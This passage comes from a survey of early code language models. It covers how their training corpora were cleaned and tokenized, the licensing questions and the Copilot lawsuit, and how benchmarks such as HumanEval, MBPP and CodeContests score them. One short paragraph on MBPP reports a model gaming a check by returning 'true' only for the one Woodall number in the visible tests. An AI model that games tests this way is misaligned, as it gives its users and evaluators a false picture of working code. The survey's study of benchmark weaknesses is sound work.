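| C | 1,772 GiB | 48.9 GiB | 2.8% | 19.7 billion | 2.7 |
| C++ | 206 GiB | 69.9 GiB | 34% | 25.5 billion | 2.9 |
| Go | 256 GiB | 21.4 GiB | 8.3% | 9.6 billion | 2.4 |
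| Java | 335 GiB | 120.3 GiB | 36% | 35.4 billion | 3.6 |
| JavaScript | 1,282 GiB | 24.7 GiB | 1.9% | 9.7 billion | 2.7 |
| Python | 197 GiB | 55.9 GiB | 28% | 19.3 billion | 3.1 |
| BigPython | 5,558 GiB | 217.3 GiB | 3.9% | 71.7 billion | 3.3 |

C, Go and JavaScript shrank the most, as they did in PolyCoder's corpus. Nijkamp and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to forks (users' personal copies of a project) and other copied repositories. Large C projects such as the Linux kernel have many copies, and minified libraries probably explain part of the loss in JavaScript.

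The two Python rows show that the share of data discarded is a poor measure of a corpus. Salesforce cleaned both collections by the same rules, but kept 28 percent of the Python from BigQuery and only 4 percent of BigPython. The BigPython download most likely contained far more copies to begin with, so its huge starting size reflects how Salesforce collected the files more than how carefully it cleaned them.

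Although Meta had excluded forks from the start, three quarters of InCoder's data was duplicated. Removing the copies reduced the corpus from about 1 TB to 250 GB. Fried and colleagues attribute the duplication to copied repositories, libraries that programmers had included in their own projects, and standard boilerplate files that come with tools such as web frameworks. The remaining steps cut the corpus by another 36 percent, to 159 GB, but removed only about 10 percent of the Python files, so the discarded files must have been either unusually large or mostly in other languages. Meta also replaced email addresses with a dummy address so that the model wouldn't memorise real ones, and removed repositories that supplied problems for some of its tests.

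### From files to tokens

Once the files are clean, software called a tokenizer splits them into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary by finding the most common character strings in a sample of text. The vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 general-purpose model, came from web pages and suits prose better than code.

OpenAI and Salesforce kept the existing GPT vocabulary and added tokens for runs of spaces, and Salesforce also added tokens for runs of tabs. Hugging Face and the PolyCoder team built new vocabularies from their own code datasets, with PolyCoder using a random 5 percent of its data. DeepMind built its vocabulary from a mixture of GitHub code and contest problems, and it has only 8,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-2. Google designed PaLM's vocabulary to preserve all spacing and split every number into separate digits.

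Meta went furthest with InCoder, whose tokenizer lets a single token span several words as long as it stays on one line. Most tokenizers don't let a token cross the space between two words. In InCoder's, the phrase `import numpy as np`, which loads a mathematics library and appears at the top of many Python files, is one token. InCoder's tokenizer needs 45 percent fewer tokens than GPT-2's to encode the same data.

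A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, 2,048 in InCoder's case. With 45 percent fewer tokens per file, about 80 percent more code fits within that limit. Codex's added tokens reduce the token count by 30 percent, so about 43 percent more code fits.

Some teams also labelled their files. Salesforce put the programming language's name at the start of each file in CodeGen's six-language corpus. For InCoder, Meta added details such as the file's name and its repository's star count, placing each detail at the start of the file half the time and at the end otherwise. The model could therefore learn both to write code that fits a given label and to predict the label from the code.

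### Why the gigabytes don't compare

The ranking of these corpora by size depends on whether one counts all code or only Python. AlphaCode's corpus is four and a half times as large as Codex's but contains only a third as much Python. PolyCoder's is 60 percent larger than Codex's but has a tenth of the Python. For a Python test such as HumanEval, the amount of Python, shown in the last column of the first table, is a better guide than the total.

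Dataset sizes aren't always comparable, even within one language. A gigabyte of AlphaCode's data probably contains less repetition than a gigabyte of PolyCoder's, because DeepMind used a broader definition of a duplicate.

The number of tokens in a gigabyte also depends on the programming language. With CodeGen's tokenizer, a gigabyte of Go makes about 420 million tokens and a gigabyte of Java about 270 million, probably because Java programmers favour long English names that the GPT vocabulary covers well. Token counts are also hard to compare between models, since each tokenizer divides text differently. In one experiment, Fried and colleagues trained a small model on 49 GB of Python, which InCoder's tokenizer divided into 11 billion tokens. CodeGen's tokenizer would have produced about 15 billion from the same files, assuming as many tokens per gigabyte as in BigPython.

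Reported data sizes also depend on whether repeated sources are counted more than once. The InCoder paper's table of other models' training data lists 730 GB of material other than code for GPT-J and 1,200 GB for CodeGen, but both figures refer to the same part of the Pile. The smaller is its size on disk, and the larger counts repeated sources each time a model goes through them. The table also labels gibibytes as gigabytes, which is a small error.

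Published comparisons of PaLM's Python data with Codex's differ widely. Narang and Chowdhery write that PaLM's training used 50 times less Python code than Codex's. Fried and colleagues estimate about 20 GB of Python for PaLM-Coder, eight times less than Codex's 159 GB. The two comparisons may well be compatible. OpenAI made about two passes through its Python data, which raises the amount used in training but not the size of the corpus, and the 20 GB presumably includes the extra Python that Google used to turn PaLM into PaLM-Coder.

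### Errors in later comparisons

Several mistakes about these corpora have spread through papers that compare the models. Most come from confusing figures for different stages of cleaning.

Chen and colleagues report that they took the Python files for Codex from 54 million software repositories of all kinds. Xu and colleagues mistakenly describe these as 54 million public Python repositories. Many may have held no Python, so this description probably greatly overstates the number of Python projects behind Codex.

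Xu and colleagues make a more consequential error about CodeParrot. They give its training data as 180 GB and call that comparable to Codex's, but 180 GB was the size before cleaning. They mention that Hugging Face then cut the data by 70 percent, which would leave 54 GB, and Fried and colleagues list 50 GB. Codex had about three times as much Python as CodeParrot. Anyone who believes the two datasets were equal will attribute too much of the gap between the models' scores to model size.

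The table in the InCoder paper gives the correct figure for CodeParrot but lists Codex at 180 GB, OpenAI's figure from before the last round of filtering. The survey by Kaddour and colleagues gives the correct 159 GB for Codex but describes it as a raw dataset, when it is what remained after all the filtering.

The same survey describes InCoder's corpus as 159 GB, split about equally between Python, Stack Overflow and code in other languages. The coincidence that Codex and InCoder both ended up with 159 GB of code may not have helped. In fact InCoder's 159 GB is all code, 52 GB of it in Python and 107 GB in other languages, and the 57 GB from Stack Overflow comes on top. The total is 216 GB, and code in other languages makes up half of it. (For reasons they don't explain, Fried and colleagues put the full training data at 204 GB in their table of experiments.)

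### Code corpora since 2025

The filtering rules used in 2021 and 2022 take little compute, but they check only the form of a file, so a badly written program with short lines passes all of them. Developers have since begun using language models to judge the content as well.

ByteDance used a model to filter the training code for Seed-Coder, a family of models with 8 billion parameters released in 2025. Its researchers argued that hand-written filtering rules are laborious to maintain for dozens of languages and reflect their writers' biases. After removing exact and near-duplicates, they had the chat model DeepSeek-V2-Chat rate about 220,000 code files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Running a large chat model on every file would have cost too much, so they used these ratings to train a scoring model with 1.3 billion parameters, ran it on the whole collection and discarded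 roughly the worst tenth.

The remaining files came to about a trillion tokens in 89 programming languages, more than five times as many as CodeGen's two code corpora together. Other material, such as web pages about programming and records of code changes, brought Seed-Coder's pre-training to 6 trillion tokens. However, a scoring model that gives high scores to tidy, well-documented code may also filter out quick scripts and contest solutions, which are often untidy but correct.

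Alibaba used a model to change the data as well as select it. For Qwen3-Coder, also released in 2025, it used the earlier Qwen2.5-Coder to clean up and rewrite noisy material. The full training corpus held 7.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of them code. People did not write all the text in such a corpus, whereas they wrote everything in the corpora in the first table apart from any generated files that slipped through the filters.

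Other developers have focused on where the data comes from. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of text containing only openly licensed and public domain works. The collection is about nine times the size of the original Pile, and the group that assembled it includes several EleutherAI researchers.

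## Whose code was it, and did its licences allow the training?

Most of the code in these corpora came from programmers who had put it on GitHub for other people to read or use. Copyright protects code from the moment someone writes it, so copying it generally requires either a licence from the author or an exception in copyright law. The common open-source licences are older than large code models and don't mention training. Some model developers therefore trained only on code whose licences set few conditions, while OpenAI relied on the US fair use exception.

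### Permissive and copyleft licences

The MIT licence is a typical permissive licence. It lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. A company can put an MIT-licensed function into a commercial program and keep the rest of the program secret.

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft licence. It allows people to copy, change and sell the code, but anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must offer the whole program's source code under the GPL. "Weak" copyleft licences, such as the Mozilla Public License, apply this rule only to the original files and any changes to them.

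Both kinds of licence usually require credit. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, the federal appeals judge Eric Miller (2026) writes that one of the most common conditions in open-source licences is attribution, which requires any copy or derivative of the code to come with the licence, including the author's name and copyright notice.

Chen and colleagues describe Codex's training data as "publicly available" code, which means only that anyone can view it. The phrase covers code under the MIT licence or the GPL, as well as code in the many public repositories that have no licence. When a repository has no licence, the author keeps nearly all rights, and GitHub's terms of service give other users only a few, such as viewing the code and copying it within the site.

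### Which developers checked licences

None of the filters that Chen and colleagues list for Codex's Python files concerns licences, so the corpus very probably included copyleft code and code with no licence. GitHub (2021) provided direct evidence of this for Copilot, the programming assistant built on Codex, when it reported that the text of the GPL came up more than 700,000 times during the model's training.

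Meta was much stricter with InCoder. Fried and colleagues accepted only repositories under the permissive MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD-2 and BSD-3 licences, and applied the same rule to the extra Python they took from BigQuery. The training data could still include material under stricter terms. Programmers often paste in other people's code, so an MIT repository can contain a GPL file. InCoder was also trained on posts from Stack Overflow, whose users publish under a Creative Commons licence. Much like copyleft, that licence requires anyone who shares an adapted version to credit the author and use the same licence.

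Nijkamp and colleagues describe BigPython, the corpus for CodeGen's last training stage, as permissively licensed. They describe the earlier six-language corpus only as open-source, a term that also covers copyleft code. Li and colleagues write that DeepMind filtered AlphaCode's data by licence, but they do not name the licences it accepted. They add that how to credit the programmers remains an open question, even for permissively licensed code. Xu and colleagues mention no licence check for PolyCoder.

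Training only on permissively licensed code avoids the question of whether a model trained on GPL code, or the programs it writes, must also be under the GPL. But it doesn't solve the problem of attribution, since all four licences Meta accepted require users to keep the copyright notice. If a model reproduces a long passage of MIT-licensed code without the notice, the code's author has much the same complaint as a GPL author would.

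### How often Copilot copied code

How much this matters in practice depends on how often models reproduce code from their training data. The GitHub study used records from an internal trial in which nearly 300 employees used an early version of Copilot. It covered 453,780 Python suggestions over 396 "user weeks", each meaning one person using Copilot for Python in one week.

Software first searched for suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with the training data, counting punctuation marks as words and ignoring spaces. An average line of code has about ten such words, so 60 words is about six lines. The search found 473 suggestions. Removing near-repeats left 185, and the researcher judged 144 of those uninteresting: repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that nearly everyone would write the same way. The other 41 counted as recitations.

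That is about one suggestion in 11,000, or one recitation per user every ten weeks. At that rate, a company with a thousand such programmers would get about a hundred a week. All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot mostly recited near the start of a file, when it had little of the user's code as context.

Chen and colleagues cite this study when they state that fewer than 0.1 percent of outputs match the training data. They add that the matching code consisted of common expressions and conventions. That describes the 144 discarded cases better than the 41 recitations, and GitHub's examples include code taken almost directly from robotics coursework.

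The study probably undercounts copying, broadly defined, because it would miss a four-line passage or a longer one with enough renamed variables. When GitHub announced a tool for tracing copied code two years later, it gave a higher upper limit, saying that matches occurred in less than one percent of Copilot's suggestions and were unevenly spread across uses (GitHub, 2023). The higher figure may simply reflect a lower threshold for a match. The tool shows programmers the matching code, the repositories that contain it and their licences, so they can give credit or choose not to use the suggestion.

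### The Copilot lawsuit

On 3 November 2022, lawyers for a group of anonymous programmers filed a class action in San Francisco against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. Matthew Butterick, one of the lawyers, wrote in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (2022) that Copilot relied on "unprecedented open-source software piracy". He said the case was on behalf of possibly millions of GitHub users who had published code under eleven licences that require attribution, including MIT, Apache and the GPL.

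The programmers' two main claims concerned missing credit, and they didn't sue for copyright infringement as such. They claimed that the companies had broken the open-source licences, which they treated as contracts. They also claimed that the companies had violated section 1202 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which prohibits removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms.

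In May 2023 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed most of the other claims but let these two continue, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. At that stage the programmers could ask for an order to stop the copying but not for damages, because they hadn't shown that Copilot had already copied their own code. Skadden's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Sheds Light* (2023) notes that Tigar found a real future risk partly because of what the programmers alleged about GitHub's internal research.

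Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim in January 2024 because the programmers' examples of Copilot's output weren't identical to their code. The programmers revised the claim, and he dismissed it for good that June, in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). They had argued that Copilot must be able to copy, since GitHub offered an optional filter to block suggestions that matched public code. They also cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that larger models memorise more of their training data. Tigar replied that the filter didn't make it likely that Copilot would copy these programmers' work, and that, according to the same research, Copilot rarely produced memorised code unless the user gave it a long excerpt very similar to the training data.

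The licence claim survived. OpenAI argued that the attribution terms were conditions of the copyright licence, so a programmer whose terms it had broken could sue only for copyright infringement, not breach of contract. Tigar thought the terms probably were conditions, but held that a programmer could still choose to sue for either.

The programmers appealed against the DMCA ruling while the rest of the case was open. On 16 September 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the ruling. Miller wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work. Similar output can be evidence that someone removed a notice, as CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) points out, but similarity alone isn't enough.

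The judges declined to consider a second argument, about the data used to train the models, because the programmers hadn't raised it properly in the lower court. Another plaintiff could still make that argument.

| Claim | Position after the September 2026 ruling |
|---|---|
| Breach of open-source licences | Still open |
| Breach of contract by selling licensed code (GitHub only) | Still open |
| Removal of copyright information under the DMCA | Lost at trial court and on appeal |
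| Unjust enrichment, unfair competition, negligence, interference with business | Out of the case since January 2024 |
| Fraud, false designation of origin, breach of a California privacy law | Out of the case since May 2023 |

The programmers can still win on the contract claims, but probably for less money than they hoped, because Tigar ruled in 2024 that they could not collect punitive damages or the profits the companies had made from their code.

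### Is training fair use?

The Ninth Circuit decided what counts as removing a copyright notice. No court in the case has ruled on whether the companies needed permission to train on the code. CCIA, a technology industry association that filed a brief on the companies' side, therefore overstated the ruling when it headlined its article "The Ninth Circuit saves AI Training in DMCA Case".

The companies mainly argue that the training is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. To decide whether copying is fair use, US courts weigh its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. If training is fair use, it does not infringe copyright, whatever the terms of the licence.

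Chen and colleagues write that others had already identified training on internet data, including public GitHub repositories, as fair use. They cite OpenAI's own 2019 submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office, which is better evidence of the company's position than of the law. They also argue that Codex resembles autocomplete in a document editor, since users control what they accept and the finished work is still their own. CCIA also considers such training fair use and warns that broad liability for output resembling existing code would suppress AI development.

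*Judge Dismisses Key Arguments in AI Copyright Lawsuit Against GitHub*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says AI should be free to do with data whatever people may legally and ethically do, including study and learn from open-source code. This is a reasonable argument for letting a model learn general patterns, but a weaker defence of recitation, because a person who copies a long passage from memory also has to follow the licence.

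Opponents base their case on the conditions that programmers attached to their code. Waters (2022), in *Class Action Against GitHub Copilot*, quotes the programmers' side as arguing that Microsoft may not treat open-source code "as if it were in the public domain". On this view, programmers gave their code away in return for credit or, with the GPL, a promise to share improvements, and the companies took it without meeting those conditions. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022) calls the problem serious but urges a careful response that involves the open-source community.

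GitHub may also have had permission already. *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, a white paper on the website of the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, suggests that GitHub's terms of service may allow it to use code that people upload. That argument would help GitHub more than other developers who downloaded the same code. It also doesn't cover every upload, because a user who uploads someone else's program can't grant rights that belong to its author.

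US courts have begun to rule on fair use in other AI cases, with mixed results. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the legal research company Ross Intelligence could not rely on fair use when it trained its system on summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. Ross has asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). A federal judge in California accepted Meta's fair use defence for training a model on books without their authors' consent. The authors asked for permission to appeal (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

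### The Stack

In November 2022, the month of the lawsuit, the BigCode project published The Stack, a code corpus meant to avoid these problems. BigCode is an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. The Stack held 3.1 terabytes of code, about 20 times as much as Codex's corpus, and anyone who accepted its terms could download it.

The project accepted only code under licences it classed as permissive, but it misclassified some. *The Stack* (2022), the paper on the corpus, acknowledges that the first list included the Mozilla, Eclipse and LGPL licences, which are weak copyleft. Code under these licences made up less than 0.5 percent of the Python data. For version 1.1, the team removed this code and adopted a list of 193 permissive licences based on ratings by the Blue Oak Council, which classifies open-source licences. The new version also expanded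 the corpus from 30 programming languages to 358.

BigCode also let programmers look up their GitHub username in a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?" and ask the project to remove their code from later versions. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, dates the formal opt-out to The Stack v2 of 2024, but version 1.1 already left out code whose owners had asked for its removal by mid-November 2022. An opt-out requires programmers to act, though, and it can't remove their code from models already trained on it.

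BigCode's own experiments suggest that the licence filter did little harm to performance. Models with 350 million parameters, trained only on the permissively licensed Python code, matched published HumanEval results for similar models. BigCode later relaxed its rule for The Stack v2, which has about 900 billion tokens and also includes files for which the project found no licence.

### Did legal risk keep corpora private?

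Publishing a corpus carries a legal risk that private training doesn't, because the publisher gives other people copies of the code. There is little evidence that developers kept their corpora private for that reason in 2021 and 2022, although it would be a natural reason for a company to do so.

The best-documented withdrawal of training data is that of Books3, a part of The Pile containing nearly 200,000 books. The site hosting The Pile took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other copyright holders. This shows that publishing a corpus can draw complaints, but it happened more than two years after The Pile's release and did not involve its GitHub code.

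Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, wrote in 2025 that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits prevented them from releasing work involving training data. Her account is second-hand, and the Copilot lawsuit came too late to influence the makers of Codex, AlphaCode or InCoder, who had all announced their models by April 2022.

Developers' decisions about publishing training data don't follow a simple pattern of legal caution. Hugging Face published CodeParrot's training data, which included GPL code, while Meta kept InCoder's private despite its strict licence filter. Chen and colleagues discuss the legal implications of Codex but not whether to publish its training data. Commercial advantage could explain this omission as well as legal caution could, since a cleaned corpus would have helped competitors build a similar model.

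## How were the models tested, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The developers tested their models by giving them programming problems, running the resulting programs and counting how many worked. HumanEval, the problem set OpenAI published with Codex, came closest to being a common test. But a fair number of wrong programs passed it, and the teams did not all use it in the same way.

### Running programs instead of comparing text

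Researchers used to score most code-writing models by comparing their output with a human-written program for the same task. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. BLEU works badly for code. If the reference solution is `return price + tax`, the wrong answer `return price - tax` matches it almost perfectly, while the correct answer `return sum([tax, price])` matches it much less.

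Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for the largest Codex model's answers to HumanEval and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two sets of scores overlapped so much that a higher BLEU score did not reliably indicate working code. Austin and colleagues also found little correlation between BLEU and correctness for Google's model.

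Both teams therefore relied on unit tests, which call a function with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Programmers judge each other's code similarly. These tests require running code that nobody has read, so OpenAI used a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a harmful program from damaging the host computer or sending data out over the network.

### What a HumanEval problem looks like

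Each of the 164 problems consists of a function's first line, a docstring, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The model receives only the first line and the docstring. Here is one of them, with a shortened docstring and one possible answer:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) => 12
    """
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
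```

Python counts positions from 0, so the even positions in this list hold 5 and 7, which add up to 12. A program that counted from 1 would look at 8 and 1 instead, return 1 and fail. The largest Codex model passes the tests for this function in about 17 percent of its attempts.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained answers to many published ones. They knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Some of the handwritten problems are still standard exercises, however, such as checking whether a number is prime.

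The set also has only 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 percentage points. If they are a sample of all problems of this kind, a score of 30 percent has a margin of error of 7 points either way. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, since both are tested on the same problems, but a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better.

### How pass@k works

A model that picks its tokens at random writes a different program at each attempt, so a score based on one attempt per problem is noisy. Pass@k is the expected share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2019, Sumith Kulal and colleagues measured it by generating exactly k programs per problem and checking whether any passed, but the result still varied a good deal by chance.

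Chen and colleagues reduced this variation by generating more programs than they needed, usually 200 per problem. For each problem they then calculated the chance that a random selection of k programs would include at least one that passed:

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of programs generated, c is the number that pass, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k selected programs are wrong.

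Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 2 of them pass. There are 252 ways to choose 5 programs from the 10, and 56 ways to choose 5 from the 8 wrong ones. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

A common-sense shortcut gives too low a result on average. It treats each of the five attempts as having a separate 20 percent chance of passing, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. This allows the same program to be drawn twice, which wastes an attempt. The error persists with larger samples. If 2 of 200 programs pass, pass@100 is 0.75 by the formula and 0.63 by the shortcut. Two teams with identical models could therefore publish quite different figures for pass@100 if only one used the shortcut.

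A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct program among the hundred generated. A programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool usually can't, because the tests don't exist yet. Chen and colleagues tried a way to choose without tests, using a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions. They generated 100 programs per problem and chose the one whose tokens had the highest average log probability. This solved 44.5 percent of the problems, compared with 37.7 percent for a single attempt and 77.5 percent when they used the unit tests to choose.

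### Temperature

The score also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most probable token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. At 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigns it, and at values in between it exaggerates the differences between those probabilities.

For example, suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent. The software chooses the second token about 0.1 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and about 15 percent of the time at 0.8.

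A low temperature, which keeps the model close to its first choice, is usually best for a single attempt. Over a hundred attempts, it produces many near-copies of the same program, and if that program is wrong, most of the attempts fail. A higher temperature makes each program a little less likely to work, but the programs vary more, which helps because pass@k requires only one success. For the 679-million-parameter Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

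The best temperature depends on k and can differ between models, so using a single value would put some models at a disadvantage. Researchers therefore often tried several temperatures and reported the highest score for each k. Nijkamp and colleagues used 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 for CodeGen. Chen and colleagues tried three temperatures for GPT-Neo but only two for GPT-J. Choosing the best of several results on the test itself makes the scores too high, though the effect should be small with 200 programs per problem.

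### The other tests

Four other tests matter for comparing these models. (Researchers also translated HumanEval into other programming languages and adapted it to test infilling.)

| Test | Problems used for testing | Unit tests per problem | Task | Models tested include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.7 | Complete a Python function | Codex, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, PolyCoder, CodeGen, InCoder, PaLM-Coder |
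| MBPP | 500 of 974 | 3 | Write a short Python function | Google's 137-billion-parameter model, CodeGen, InCoder, Codex API models |
| APPS | 5,000 | 21 | Write a whole program | GPT-Neo, Codex, AlphaCode |
| CodeContests | 117 for validation, 165 for the final test | About 204 | Solve a contest problem | AlphaCode |
| Multi-turn benchmark | 115 | 5 | Write a program in steps | CodeGen, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Codex API models |

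For MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), Google paid crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python to write short problems, each with a solution and three tests. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes all three tests in the prompt, so a model can in principle cheat. When asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), Google's model once wrote a program that simply returned "true" for 383, the one Woodall number in the tests. Austin and colleagues found such cases very rare. The model solved only three fewer problems when shown one test instead of three, which suggests that it made little use of the tests.

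In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published APPS, a set of 10,000 problems at three difficulty levels, half of them for training. A model has to write a complete program that reads input and prints output, unlike most of the code Codex was trained on. Each problem statement includes a few worked examples, which Chen and colleagues used to filter Codex's programs. They generated 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples and submitted one of the rest. This raised Codex's score on the introductory problems from 4 to 23 percent. The Codex paper reports both figures as forms of pass@1, "raw" and "filtered", so an APPS score means little without knowing how many programs were generated per problem.

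Li and colleagues at DeepMind measured performance on CodeContests with n@k, the share of problems solved when the system generates k programs per problem but may submit only n of them. They mostly report 10@k because contests penalise wrong submissions. For example, with 10@100,000, the system generates 100,000 programs, chooses 10 using only information a contestant would have, and solves the problem if any of the 10 passes the hidden tests. When n equals k, the measure is the same as pass@k.

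CodeGen's multi-turn benchmark divides each problem into at least three instructions, and the model writes code after each one. In one problem, the first instruction is to store the number 100 as a string of characters, and later ones are to separate the characters, reverse them and print the result. The largest CodeGen model stored an ordinary number instead of a string, so its next step failed, though a smaller CodeGen model got it right.

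Four of the CodeGen researchers wrote the 115 problems without consulting online sources. When they gave the models all the instructions at once, the pass rate fell by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points, so the wording of a task can matter as much as a sizeable increase in model size. One weakness of the benchmark is that the test input is part of the instructions, so the model writes a new program for each input, and that program only has to work for that input.

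### No common conditions

Nobody ran any of these tests on all the models under the same conditions. HumanEval covers the most models, but DeepMind tested only a stripped-down version of AlphaCode on it. The teams also used different sampling temperatures, prompts and numbers of attempts.

The effect is largest for MBPP. Google's headline figure of 59.6 percent is the share of problems that its largest model solved at least once in 80 attempts, at a temperature of 0.5. Only about 17 percent of the individual programs passed, which is the figure to compare with another model's pass@1. The prompt also included three solved problems, and many other choices of examples gave much lower scores. With no examples, the model solved 43 percent of the problems.

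Nijkamp and colleagues tested CodeGen on a cleaned-up edition of MBPP, generating 100 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.8, which lowers pass@1 scores. They took the scores for InCoder and the Codex API models from another team's paper. On 100 problems that appear in both editions of MBPP, Google's model solved 63 percent with the original wording and tests and 79 percent with the corrected ones.

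### Wrong programs that pass

A unit test checks only the inputs its author thought of. One MBPP problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. In all three tests the character appears at most twice, so a function that deletes every occurrence also passes. Every answer Google's best model gave to this problem contained that mistake. When Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number the model solved fell from 33 to 29, so about 12 percent of its apparent successes were false.

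For each dataset, Li and colleagues randomly chose 50 problems that the 1.1-billion-parameter AlphaCode had apparently solved. They read one accepted program for each problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong programs | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests before improvement | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

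APPS has more tests per problem than HumanEval but a higher error rate. Its problems are more complex, and many of the tests may check similar cases. DeepMind also generated 10,000 programs per problem for APPS and 200 for HumanEval, and generating more programs makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass the tests.

These figures include hard problems on which the only successes in 200 attempts may have been flukes. Such problems contribute little to pass@1, so the figures don't mean that 30 percent of a model's pass@1 score on HumanEval is false. With only 50 problems per dataset, the 30 percent also has a margin of error of about 13 points.

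### How DeepMind added tests

DeepMind copied the first CodeContests tests from Codeforces, which doesn't display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so many of the most demanding ones were missing. DeepMind created new inputs by making small random changes to existing ones, such as raising or lowering a number or swapping two characters. It ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected answer.

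DeepMind generated tests for each problem until it had 200 new ones or had used 10 hours of processor time. It then removed problems from the validation and final test sets if they still had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if all the expected outputs were the same. Otherwise, a program that always printed "YES" could have solved some of them.

The improvement was large, but the last column of the table shows that 42 percent of the accepted programs were correct but too slow. Contests set time limits because many problems have an easy solution that takes far too long on large inputs. A CodeContests score therefore overstates how well a system would do in a real contest, which is one reason DeepMind also entered AlphaCode's programs in simulated contests on Codeforces.

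Tests can also reject correct programs. About a quarter of the validation problems in CodeContests seem to allow more than one right answer. For example, any list that meets some condition may be correct. DeepMind accepted only the answer that most human solutions gave, so some of AlphaCode's correct programs probably counted as failures.

### EvalPlus

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did for HumanEval what DeepMind had done for contest problems. Their software, EvalPlus, increased the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. (They count 9.6 where OpenAI counts 7.7, mainly because four problems check the function on about a hundred random inputs each.)

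For each problem, the researchers showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs and asked for more difficult ones, which produced about 30 inputs. Software then altered these to create up to 1,000 more, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For about half the problems, the researchers wrote checks by hand to exclude inputs that the task didn't allow. A program passed if its output matched that of the reference solution on every input.

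This method depends on correct reference solutions, and the team found faults in 18 of OpenAI's 164. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December because a missing pair of brackets applied the 30-day limit to every month. None of the original tests had revealed this fault.

With one attempt per problem at temperature 0, the largest CodeGen model solved 44 problems under the new tests, down from 54, and the larger InCoder model solved 20, down from 26. GPT-J dropped from 20 to 17, GPT-Neo from 13 to 11 and PolyCoder from 10 to 9. The original scores of these five models were too high by 10 to 30 percent, but their order stayed the same. Across all 26 models in the study, the largest drop was 19 percent for pass@1 and 29 percent for pass@100. One would expect the larger drop for pass@100 if more attempts produce more flukes.

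Liu and colleagues also report that the extra tests changed some rankings, with SantaCoder, for example, overtaking the much larger InCoder. This example is weak evidence because SantaCoder went from two problems behind to one ahead, and it led even on the original tests when the team generated 200 programs per problem.

The study is also the closest thing to a fair comparison of the 2021 and 2022 models, since it used the same problems, temperatures and number of attempts for each. However, it ran InCoder in infilling mode and did not include Codex, AlphaCode or PaLM-Coder. Their weights were private, and OpenAI had already deprecated Codex.

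EvalPlus later added a version of MBPP with 378 problems and an average of 105 tests each, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026). The BigCode project used both extended sets to evaluate its next models in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

### Test problems in the training data

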